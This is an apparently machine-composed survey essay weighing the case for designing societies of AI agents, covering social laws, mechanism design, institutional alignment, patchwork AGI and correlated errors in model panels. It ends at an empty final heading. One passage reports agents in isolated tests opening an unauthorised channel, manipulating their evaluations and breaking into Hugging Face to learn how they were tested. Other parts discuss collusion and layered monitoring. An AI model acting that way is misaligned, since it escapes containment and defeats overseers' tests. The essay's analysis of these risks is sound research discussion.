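# Designing Societies of AI Agents to Shape Civilisation: The Case For and Against

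## What a society of AI agents is and what designing one involves

A society of AI agents is a large, lasting population of AI systems that pursue their own objectives, act with some autonomy and operate under shared rules. AI agents already bid in markets, post on social networks and write software together. Some researchers argue that people should design such populations, much as they design markets, courts and voting systems, so that the agents improve collective decisions and human lives. Critics respond that the agents may collude against outsiders, fail in ways nobody expected, or take control of decisions away from people. The proposal draws on computer science, economics and political theory, and parts of it are decades older than the language models that now make it practical.

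*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. Most current AI agents consist of a large language model and a harness, which is ordinary program code that calls the model in a loop, assembles its prompts, runs tools such as a web browser and keeps track of the task. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a traveller whose agent books a flight.

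A multi-agent system is any set of agents whose actions affect one another's success. *Artificial Social Systems*, by Moses and Tennenholtz, gives the example of a warehouse where fifty robots fetch goods for different customers and can get in each other's way. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the "vertical" problem of getting one agent to do what its principal intends from "horizontal" problems, where several principals' preferences all count. Societies of agents raise horizontal problems even if every agent serves its own principal faithfully.

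### Four properties of an agent society

Many multi-agent systems are not societies. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties that a population needs to count as a society: individualised objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale with complexity.

An objective is individualised if the agent can pursue it even against the other agents or the system that hosts it. A thousand trading agents that all maximise profit still have individualised objectives, because each maximises its own profit. Lee and colleagues treat a coding team of a planner, an executor and a reviewer as one unit of action, because the three have different jobs but no individualised objectives, and all work towards the same piece of software.

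Rules and governance are constraints that the host imposes on all members. They determine which actions the host permits, what information each agent sees, how the host settles conflicts and what happens after a violation. Agents that act for their users on the open internet and negotiate through whatever channel is available have no such shared structure, even if they interact often.

Autonomy means that the agents make most of the decisions. A user may set the goal, but the agent has to work out how to reach it. Trading algorithms on financial exchanges are not autonomous in this sense because they execute strategies that people wrote in advance, even though they have scale, strict rules and a separate profit objective for each firm. Any society on an exchange would therefore consist of the firms rather than their algorithms.

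The last property is a large population whose sustained interaction produces patterns that nobody could infer from the individual members. Two or three agents haggling over a price may have their own objectives, rules and autonomy, but they are too few for communities to form or opinions to cascade. Commercial chatbots serve billions of people but also lack this property, because they don't influence one another.

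Lee and colleagues say that their list may be incomplete. They don't specify how many agents are needed for scale, and autonomy comes in degrees. An exchange with the same firms and rulebook as before would presumably qualify if language-model agents chose their own strategies. The definition is more useful for describing how much of each of the four properties a system has than for deciding whether it qualifies. Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn each property into adjustable quantities, such as the range of actions open to an agent or the frequency of audits. By their strict standard, no valid agent society exists yet, because existing systems have only some of the properties.

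### Four kinds of system that share the name

People use "agent society" to mean at least four kinds of system, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

A work team divides up a single task. The standard team tested in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) has one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager splits a programming job into eight parts and hands them out. The coders build the program in a shared workspace but can't communicate with each other directly.

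Simulations use agents as stand-ins for people and are usually judged by how closely the agents resemble them. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a small simulated town, Smallville, with 25 characters, each based on a one-paragraph description. Software stored each character's experiences as text, periodically drew general conclusions from them, and used both to plan the character's day. The researchers then gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the characters passed on invitations, asked each other to the party as dates, and turned up together at the right time. Project Sid later ran larger populations in the video game Minecraft, and other simulations use agents in place of survey respondents or voters, as *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes. None of these agents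 acts on anyone's behalf. Park and colleagues compare theirs to animated Disney characters, which are believable but lack genuine agency.

In a population of delegates, each agent states views, votes or bargains in place of a particular principal. *Regulating Virtual Interactions* (Noriega, 2007) describes an early case, MASFIT, which let absent buyers send software agents to bid for them in several Spanish fish auctions at once, against people in the auction hall. Sandbox economies, linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another, are a more ambitious version. The important question about such a population is whether the principals end up better off, and who ends up worse off as a result.

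Agents on open platforms have no common task. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) distinguishes persistent AI-only social networks, such as Chirper.ai and Moltbook, from task teams and controlled simulations. Moltbook's agents post, comment and vote in large numbers. Lee and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from the public record how much of this activity comes from the agents' own decisions and how much from users' prompts.

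Most hopes for designed societies concern delegates, because delegates have principals who disagree. Simulated townspeople are easier to study, but agents in the social simulations Lee and colleagues reviewed had few objectives of their own. A harmonious simulated town is therefore weak evidence that agents would get along when their principals want different things.

### What a designer sets and what emerges

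A designer can decide who may join, how many agents each principal may send, and how an agent proves whom it represents. In a work team the designer also writes the agents' objectives, but delegates get theirs from their principals, and the designer can influence those objectives only indirectly, by changing incentives. The designer can also decide who can message whom and what each agent can see, and set the rules and the penalties for breaking them.

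Designers can easily overlook the boundary between a society of agents and human life. Noriega notes that in the fish auction, the label on a box has to match the fish inside, and a winning bid has to transfer ownership in the outside world. Without such links, the auction would be a game. Permeability is how far events in an agent economy and events in the human economy can affect each other, and a designer can choose to keep it low.

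Everything else, including prices, conventions, alliances and the spread of an error, comes out of the interaction. Good behaviour by each member does not guarantee good behaviour by the group. Srinivasan and colleagues asked single agents and nine-agent teams to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. No agent in any team had a hostile or conflicting goal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked in teams, the share of sepsis cases its programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. For the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the drop was about one point.

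Something similar happens in markets. Tennenholtz and Madmon, in *Artificial Social Intelligence*, discuss lenders whose scoring programs each pass a standard test of fairness between groups of borrowers. When the lenders compete for overlapping pools of customers, the market as a whole can fail the corresponding test, and a regulator who inspected the lenders one at a time would miss the failure.

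### Ten agents and a shared resource

A small example shows why this happens and what a designer can do about it. Ten agents share some computing capacity, and each may take one extra unit. Each extra unit is worth 3 to the agent that takes it, but the congestion it causes reduces every agent's benefit by 0.5, including the taker's.

If *k* of the other nine agents take a unit, an agent that holds back ends at −0.5*k*, and one that takes a unit ends at 3 − 0.5(*k* + 1), which is 2.5 − 0.5*k*. Taking a unit is better by 2.5 whatever the others do, so all ten agents take one, and each ends at 3 − (10 × 0.5) = −2. If they had all held back, each would have ended at 0.

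All ten agents taking is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own choice. An agent that held back alone would fall from −2 to −4.5. Universal restraint is not an equilibrium, because any single agent could go from 0 to 2.5 by taking. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had all held back. The best-known case is the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does would solve it. Better information would not, as Dafoe and colleagues explain, because the players already know everything relevant.

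Other failures involve no conflict of interest. When drivers must choose a side of the road, everyone keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping left. The only danger is miscoordination, where some drivers choose right and others choose left. A published convention prevents this, but it would not help the ten agents.

Mechanism design starts from the result someone wants and works back to rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. Leonid Hurwicz began the theory in the 1960s, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it in the 1970s, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2007). According to the announcement of their Nobel Prize, the theory has helped economists identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures.

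In the example, any fee above 2.5 per extra unit makes restraint the better choice, as would a ban with a large enough penalty. The choice between a fee and a ban matters when principals differ in ways the designer cannot see. Suppose the unit is worth 4 to one agent and 6 to another. Each unit taken costs the group 5 in total, so the group gains if the second agent takes one and loses if the first does. A ban would stop both agents, and a fee of 2.6 would stop neither. With a fee of 4.5, which equals the harm to the other nine agents, the first agent would lose 1 by taking the unit and the second would gain 1, so only the second takes it. The designer can set this fee without knowing what the unit is worth to each agent. If the designer catches only half of all takers, the fee has to exceed 5 to deter even the original agents, who value the unit at 3.

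### From robot traffic rules to language-model agents

Researchers were designing societies of machines before the web was in common use. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) anticipated a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. If one person programmed them all, that person would have to start again whenever a robot arrived or left. Without common rules, the robots would have to negotiate constantly. As a middle way, they proposed a social law, a set of constraints, such as keeping to the right of the path, that every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey.

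They proved what such laws can achieve on a grid of *n* by *n* squares. Under a crude law, all robots follow one winding circuit through the entire grid. They never collide, but a robot may have to pass through nearly all *n*² squares to reach a nearby one. Under a subtler law, robots travel in one-way lanes, and whichever robot reaches a junction first has priority. If the robots can see adjacent squares and are few relative to the size of the grid, they still never collide, and a trip that takes *t* steps on an empty grid takes roughly *t* + 2*n*, which is about three times as long for a trip of *n* steps.

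Finding a good law automatically is harder. The problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as cases grow. Moses and Tennenholtz took some comfort in the fact that a designer can check a proposed law efficiently and before any robot moves. They called the central difficulty the "golden mean" problem. Every restriction removes options from an agent but also makes the other agents more predictable, and too much or too little restriction leaves agents unable to reach their goals.

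This work assumed that agents would obey the laws. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objected that an agent might do better by breaking a law that all the others obey. Tennenholtz (1998) agreed that some laws may be irrational to follow when agents have different designers. A robot gains nothing by driving on the left among robots that keep right, because it only causes collisions, but it could gain by breaking a law against taking the extra unit. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still lists why agents would comply among the field's basic questions.

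Electronic institutions enforce their rules through software. In the fish auction at Blanes, in Catalonia, an auctioneer calls falling prices until a buyer says "mine", and the house has already checked that the buyer can pay. Noriega recounts how researchers turned this auction into a program. Two software bidders with the same strategy could bid identically and block the sale, so the researchers had to add a tie-breaking rule. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) generalised the design. Each agent takes on a role, each role permits certain messages at certain stages, and some messages create obligations that the platform enforces. The platform can do this without any information about how an agent works internally. However, it covers only what happens on the platform, so it would miss a side deal that two bidders made elsewhere.

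In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues brought this and related work together into an agenda for "cooperative AI", which covers how agents understand one another, communicate, make commitments and build institutions. They argued, in part, that machine learning had concentrated on the wrong games. In machine learning papers, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, such as chess and poker, compared with 2% in economics papers. They also warned that cooperative skills can be used to exclude or coerce outsiders.

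The language-model agents that followed *Generative Agents* in 2023 negotiate in ordinary language, and designers no longer have to program their moves in advance. Yet Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, find surprisingly little of the earlier research in today's agent software. One exception is *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which starts from social laws and electronic institutions to govern language-model agents in a simulated market. Tennenholtz and Madmon have returned to traffic, proposing "hybrid" social laws that place different demands on human drivers and self-driving cars. They cite simulations in which such rules, including a lane reserved for self-driving cars that carry enough passengers, reduced average delays.

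## Stating what the society is for

Mechanism design works back from a desired outcome, so a designer has to decide what an agent society is for before choosing its rules. Researchers have given three main arguments for designing such societies: that intelligence grows through social organisation, that an agent economy is forming whether or not anyone designs it, and that powerful AI may first appear in groups. Google researchers wrote or co-wrote all three, so they are less independent than they look. The arguments also leave open what people should gain and how to measure it.

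### The argument from social intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the familiar picture of AI's future in which one system improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any one member was involved. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribe who kept the accounts did not understand their role in the economy.

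The next premise is that AI continues this sequence, because language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication. Evans and colleagues also cite their own experiments, in which reasoning models seem to produce debates among several internal perspectives. They conclude that the next leap will come from richer social systems of people and AI agents, and that building institutions for agents deserves as much effort as building the agents.

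Even if the history is right, the conclusion may not follow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which intelligence can build on itself: better designs, accumulated knowledge, and division of labour. The human design is genetic and changes slowly, so recent human gains came mostly from knowledge and cooperation. AI developers can change a model's code and hardware quickly, so the historical pattern may reflect a constraint that AI doesn't have. The past decade of AI supports this view. The computing power used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, and most of it went into better individual models.

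Division of labour among today's agents is also shallow. Developers often create "specialists" by giving one general-purpose model different sets of instructions. According to Genewein and colleagues, the gains often come from many copies working in parallel, and it is still an open question how far a group of near-identical models can outperform its members working separately.

Large numbers alone don't produce collective intelligence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, posted 2,158 very difficult exam questions on Moltbook, which hosts more than two million agents. The discussion threads reached the right answer to 0.14% of them. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. The threads scored so low mainly because 98.4% of the posts drew no comments. On the 35 questions that did draw comments, the threads got three right and the two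 models got five and seven, but 35 questions are too few to tell much about groups that talk. Evans and colleagues could fairly reply that Moltbook lacks the roles and institutions they recommend.

Their historical argument is also weaker evidence against a single dominant system than they suggest. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives their conclusion some support for a different reason. It argues that a system that only works on itself learns nothing new about the outside world, so intelligence is more likely to develop across billions of people and machines. But one system can have many points of contact with the world. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) counts a fleet of reconnaissance drones with one decision-making centre as a single agent. Genewein and colleagues describe collectives made of copies of one model, with a shared goal and enough bandwidth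 for a central planner to communicate with every member. Such a collective would be a new form of social organisation, as the historical argument predicts, but to everyone outside it would also be a single dominant system. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect many interacting processes, but little reason to think they will be independent centres of power.

### Institutional alignment

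The essay's practical proposal doesn't depend on the history. Developers commonly align a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and argue that the method can't scale to billions of agents. They propose institutional alignment instead, which uses lasting roles, rules and consequences to make a population of agents behave well.

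Its basic unit is the role protocol, which specifies what the holder of a role may and must do. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Agents in some roles would check agents in others. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether a risk assessment by an executive agency's AI meets constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues warn that without such systems, the US Securities and Exchange Commission would be sending business school graduates with spreadsheets to fight collusion among AI-assisted trading platforms. People would hold some of the roles.

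Lee and colleagues also argue that safety is partly a property of the institutions that agents inhabit. *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a property of the whole system, because agents that seem aligned in isolation may form collusive coalitions through repeated contact. It presents institutions as a complement to training. This is easier to defend than presenting them as an alternative, because an institution can survive a few corrupt members but not a membership that is all looking for ways around its rules.

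Another weakness of the comparison with human institutions is that these institutions often rely on lasting identities, reputations and reciprocity, as Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*. A judge who takes a bribe risks their career, whereas an agent expelled for cheating could return as a new copy. Törnberg therefore proposes holding the people or organisations that operate agents accountable, and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

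Those records would also matter for audits, because separate roles provide little protection when the agents in them make correlated errors. Suppose a hiring system makes an unfair decision in 10% of cases, and an independent auditor misses one in ten of these, leaving 1% of all cases unfair and undetected. If the auditor runs on the same model and has exactly the same blind spots, the figure stays at 10%.

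### The argument from default

Firms and public bodies are deploying agents in shopping, software, health care and research, and new technical standards let those agents find and deal with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that these developments will together produce a new layer of the economy. This layer could arise by design or by accident, and its boundary with the human economy could be more or less permeable. On the current path, it will be accidental and highly permeable.

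Tomašev and colleagues see two main dangers in that combination. One is contagion. Automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden market collapse in the "flash crash" of 2010, and a similar failure among agents could spill over into the human economy. The other is inequality. Early studies suggest that people with more capable negotiating agents get better deals, and agents can negotiate far more often than people can. They conclude that the question is now how to build an agent economy that people can steer, rather than whether to create one.

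Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate insulation is hard to achieve, and the accidental outcome more likely, because permeability results from many separate choices that no single actor controls. This is the main difficulty with their argument. If each firm earns more by letting its agents trade freely with the human economy, while the risk of a crash falls on everyone, no firm gains by closing its own boundary alone. The ten agents that shared computing capacity were in the same position, and a fee solved their problem only because someone had the power to charge it. If the argument succeeds, it supports a regulator or standards body that can bind many firms at once. An individual designer can do little with it beyond one platform.

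The choice between design and accident is also a matter of degree. Anthropic and Google designed the best-known standards for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, but neither designed the economy that may grow out of them. Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully permeable, unplanned agent economy would in practice amount to agents taking part in the existing human economy. That economy already has contract law, consumer protection and financial supervision, so governments could extend these rules as well as build new markets. Tomašev and colleagues expect decisions to differ by sector, with sealed trials for agents in high-risk sectors and perhaps none elsewhere.

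### The argument from safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods are designed for an AGI that one developer builds as a single system and can test before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) question whether AGI will take this form. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, general capability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

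The hypothesis rests on several premises. In late 2025, individual models had patchy skills. They could reason like experts on some hard problems but made embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Agents also had different tools and surrounding software, so one could make up for what another lacked. To produce a financial analysis, for example, one agent might delegate the search for company filings to a second, the extraction of figures to a third and the trend calculations to a fourth. Common standards make such delegation easy, and it often saves money because a cheaper specialist is good enough. If enough agents were connected in this way, the network could do things that no single agent could, and testing the agents individually would not reveal this.

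This could happen without anyone noticing. To detect it, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They add that it could happen slowly if agents remain expensive to deploy, since the network would then stay sparse.

The premise about individual models has quickly become dated. The hypothesis drew on evidence that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. As single models get stronger, they have less need for a patchwork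 of others to supply missing skills, and general capability becomes more likely to appear in one model first. Cheaper computing also weakens the cost premise. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year, so using a specialist model saves less and running far more copies of the generalist becomes affordable.

The evidence has become stronger for the remaining claim, that tests of single models can miss what a group does. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents through internal cybersecurity tests that were meant to keep them isolated. The agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and achieved results that isolated agents were unlikely to have managed. They also tried to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of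 them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about how OpenAI was testing them. The incident shows that a population can acquire abilities and aims that its operator neither assigned nor expected, although this population was not a patchwork of weak specialists.

Genewein and colleagues, one of whom helped propose the patchwork hypothesis, have since extended the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than large human organisations. They discuss groups of AGI systems as one route to it. The members of such a group may already be as capable as people, and the concern is what they could do together.

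Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The layers reinforce one another only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a population of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. This advantage holds only to the extent that the agents' dealings are visible. The July incident counts against it, since the agents coordinated through a channel that was not supposed to exist.

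### Designing the rules of interaction

All three arguments support designing the rules between agents. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) traces this approach to Rosenschein and Zlotkin's 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, which focused on designing the rules of negotiation rather than the negotiators.

*Levels of Social Orchestration for Agentic Systems* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) calls its version "protocol-centric intelligence". Its main example is the living bridge that army ants build across a gap. An ant crosses if there is another ant in front of it, and otherwise becomes part of the bridge. No ant needs to understand the structure. But ants have almost no conflicts of interest. Chopra and colleagues accept that pandemics and climate change are harder because individual and collective interests diverge.

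Chopra and colleagues rank agent systems in five levels. Agents at the first level inform a person, those at the second carry out tasks, and those at the third coordinate in local networks of hundreds. Fourth-level systems simulate millions of people to find rules that work well, and fifth-level systems put such rules into effect and keep adjusting them to the results. The simulations are differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in a rule would alter the outcome and use this to improve the rule. Conventional mechanism design looks for one fixed protocol that does well on some outcome measure. Chopra and colleagues want to learn a function that selects a protocol for each state of the population, so that the rules for testing in an epidemic, for example, would change as infections spread.

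Chopra and colleagues' best evidence for scale comes from prediction. In a model of New York City, 8.4 million simple agents predicted city-wide behaviour better than a smaller number of sophisticated language-model agents. This is compatible with the failure on Moltbook, because a simulation's code makes its agents interact and nothing on Moltbook makes agents do so. The result also falls far short of showing that a fifth-level system would benefit a real city. Their examples of that level are invented, such as a restaurant owner who cuts crowding in the lobby by 40% by spacing reservations 22 minutes apart instead of 15. They admit that such systems may be hard to formally prove safe, and recommend proving what they can, measuring the rest in simulation and expanding gradually.

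The mathematics takes *f* as given, so someone has to choose it, and that choice sets the society's purpose. A system designed to minimise crowding will reduce crowding, whether or not that is what people most need.

### Measuring what people gain

The stated purposes vary a good deal. *Virtual Agent Economies* aims at humanity's long-term collective flourishing, an attractive goal but hard to test. Yang and Zhai expect humans and AI to "co-author" civilisation, and their one absolute principle is that humanity must continue. A world in which people survived in poverty, with no say over their lives, would satisfy that principle.

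Human development is a more demanding goal but can still be measured. It means expanding what people can actually do and be, including their ability to live a long life, learn, move about safely and take part in decisions. The idea comes largely from the economist Amartya Sen, and the UN Development Programme has published reports on it since 1990. Its Human Development Index combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person. The programme's 2025 report, *A Matter of Choice*, applied the approach to AI and called for an economy in which AI complements people instead of competing with them.

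Sen's approach separates what people achieve from what they are free to achieve. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. This difference matters whenever agents act for people. In another of Chopra and colleagues' illustrations, a man's agents guide him through a music festival and might delay his water break by five minutes to prevent a bottleneck. He still gets his water, but whether his abilities have grown depends on whether he knew about the delay and could have refused it.

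Chopra and colleagues come closest to linking agent societies with human welfare. They frame their goal as human flourishing, and chart earnings per working person and the Gini index, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to close to 1, when one person has everything. But their example protocols target lobby crowding and festival queues, and they don't show how any protocol would change earnings or inequality. Most other work measures the agents' own society, as the table shows.

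| Work | What it measures or proposes to measure | What remains unknown about people |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Correct answers, use of shared information and replies among agents | Whether anyone would benefit from better discussions |
| Törnberg | Discoveries, accuracy and error correction, and separately, whether agents keep to set goals and rules | Whether the goals are legitimate and who gains from the discoveries |
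| Tomašev and colleagues on patchwork AGI | The hardest tasks that groups complete, and the growth of tightly connected clusters | Whether the new capability widens or narrows people's choices |
| Lee and colleagues on shopping | How other agents' reviews and persuasion affect purchases | Whether buyers get what they need |

These measures can move in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues suggest that if agents trust one another's recommendations, a platform could display agent-written reviews to raise its purchase rate. They also suggest banning tactics that mislead buyers' agents. The platform would count a rise in purchases as a success whether or not people were buying what they wanted.

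Suppose 200 patients want 100 appointments at a clinic, and each patient has an agent that competes for one. Half of the agents are strong negotiators and half are weak. Under one set of rules, the patients with strong agents get 50 appointments and those with weak agents get the other 50. Under a second set, the split is 90 to 10. Both sets of rules fill every appointment within seconds, and no agent breaks a rule, so they would score equally on a measure of the agents' market. But a patient with a weak agent has a 50% chance of seeing a doctor under the first set and a 10% chance under the second.

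The Human Development Index would not show this difference, because it describes whole countries and changes slowly, so the designer needs a local measure of the same kind. For the clinic, the purpose might be that at least 90% of patients, including those without an agent, can see a doctor within a week if they want to, compared with 70% under the telephone system the agents would replace. Patients should also be able to turn down an appointment that their agent accepted. A trial could show that a design falls short of this target, but, as Törnberg notes, experiments cannot test whether a goal is legitimate. The clinic would have to settle that with its patients, including those without an agent.

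## Checking whether a group of agents does better than one

A designer with a measurable purpose, such as getting 90% of a clinic's patients an appointment within a week, still has to show that a group of agents achieves it better than one agent would. Groups usually use more computing, so a fair comparison gives the group and the single agent the same amount. With equal computing, groups do much better on some tasks and much worse on others. The result depends a lot on whether the agents in the group make different mistakes.

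### When many judgements beat one

The oldest argument for groups is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each judge picks the right one with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, a majority of an odd number of judges is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

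If three judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each of eleven judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

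The weak assumption is that the judges' errors are independent. Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if knowing that one judge erred doesn't help you predict whether another did, and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. The effective number of independent judges is then *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A hundred agents with *r* = 0.3 are equivalent to 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3, independent judges. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

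The formula comes from the variance of the share of judges who are right. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains, this variance shrinks towards zero as independent judges are added, but with correlated errors it levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)*r*. The majority's accuracy also levels off, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives its limit for one standard model of correlated errors. For judges who are right 60% of the time and whose errors correlate at 0.3, the limit is about 65%, so even an unlimited number of them would do no better than three independent judges of the same accuracy.

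Real panels of models are in roughly this position. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent votes. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

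An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of the human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items that divided them. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. But the effective number was also about two when the models chose the better of two AI answers.

### How alike different models are

Averaging one model's repeated answers to the same question removes only part of its error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models estimated unknown quantities. Each model's answers scattered almost independently around its average, so averaging removed the scatter but left the error in the average itself. Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and their average errors correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 between pairs of models, after adjusting for a few extreme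 questions.

Giving agents different instructions doesn't necessarily help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics by giving each attempt its own strategy, such as starting from small cases or working backwards, and the errors were still correlated.

A majority vote can discard a correct answer that some of the agents gave. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), but a group could only reach that score by knowing which model to believe on each question. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

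If every model in a pool gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds that the share of such questions is close to zero on multiple-choice tests but not on open-ended mathematics and code. The same graduate-level science questions showed this difference when asked in both formats. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a pool of models look more complementary than it would be in practice.

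When one model checks another, as in the earlier example of the hiring auditor, their errors are usually partly correlated. Suppose each wrongly accepts 10% of false claims. The formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the share that both accept as 0.01 + 0.09*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. That share is 4.2% for *r* = 0.36 and 3.3% for *r* = 0.26. Halving both error rates while keeping *r* at 0.36 would lower it to about 2%, so in this example better accuracy helps more than a modest gain in diversity.

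Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations among fifteen models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

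Choosing models more carefully can still help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by compressing pairs of responses to unrelated prompts and checking how much structure they shared. Groups of five models chosen to be diverse by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning brought no such benefit once this measure was held fixed. The improvement is useful, but the models' errors are still far from independent, and the tests covered questions with fixed answers rather than agents at work. Similarity is also a problem for delegates, whose opinions may be more uniform than those of the people they represent.

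### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues base part of their case for agent societies on experiments with single models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason in writing before they answer. On 8,262 problems, these models asked and answered their own questions, changed perspective and reconciled conflicting views more often than comparable chat models, even after allowing for the length of the text.

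The researchers then amplified an internal signal linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a much smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing the signal lowered it to 23.8%. They also trained small models on such puzzles after first showing them solutions written as either dialogues or monologues. By step 150 of training, a Llama model that had seen dialogues solved about 40% of the puzzles, compared with about 18% for one that had seen monologues. For a Qwen model, the dialogues mainly sped up learning. The same model without the dialogues eventually caught up, and it developed conversational habits even though the training rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers.

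These results are good evidence that a conversational style of reasoning can help a small model with this kind of puzzle. The reason is less clear, because amplifying the surprise signal also made the model check its results much more often, and checking doesn't require several voices. Evans and colleagues go further and write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of leading reasoning models on hard tasks. But the study's evidence for the large models is only a statistical analysis of which behaviours went along with correct answers.

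None of the experiments used separate agents. The voices in one model's reasoning share a memory and a goal, lose no information when they communicate, and don't act for principals who disagree with each other. The findings therefore provide little evidence about whether real groups of agents work. They may even weaken the case for such groups, because a single model that argues with itself is harder for a group to outperform.

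### One agent against several on the same budget

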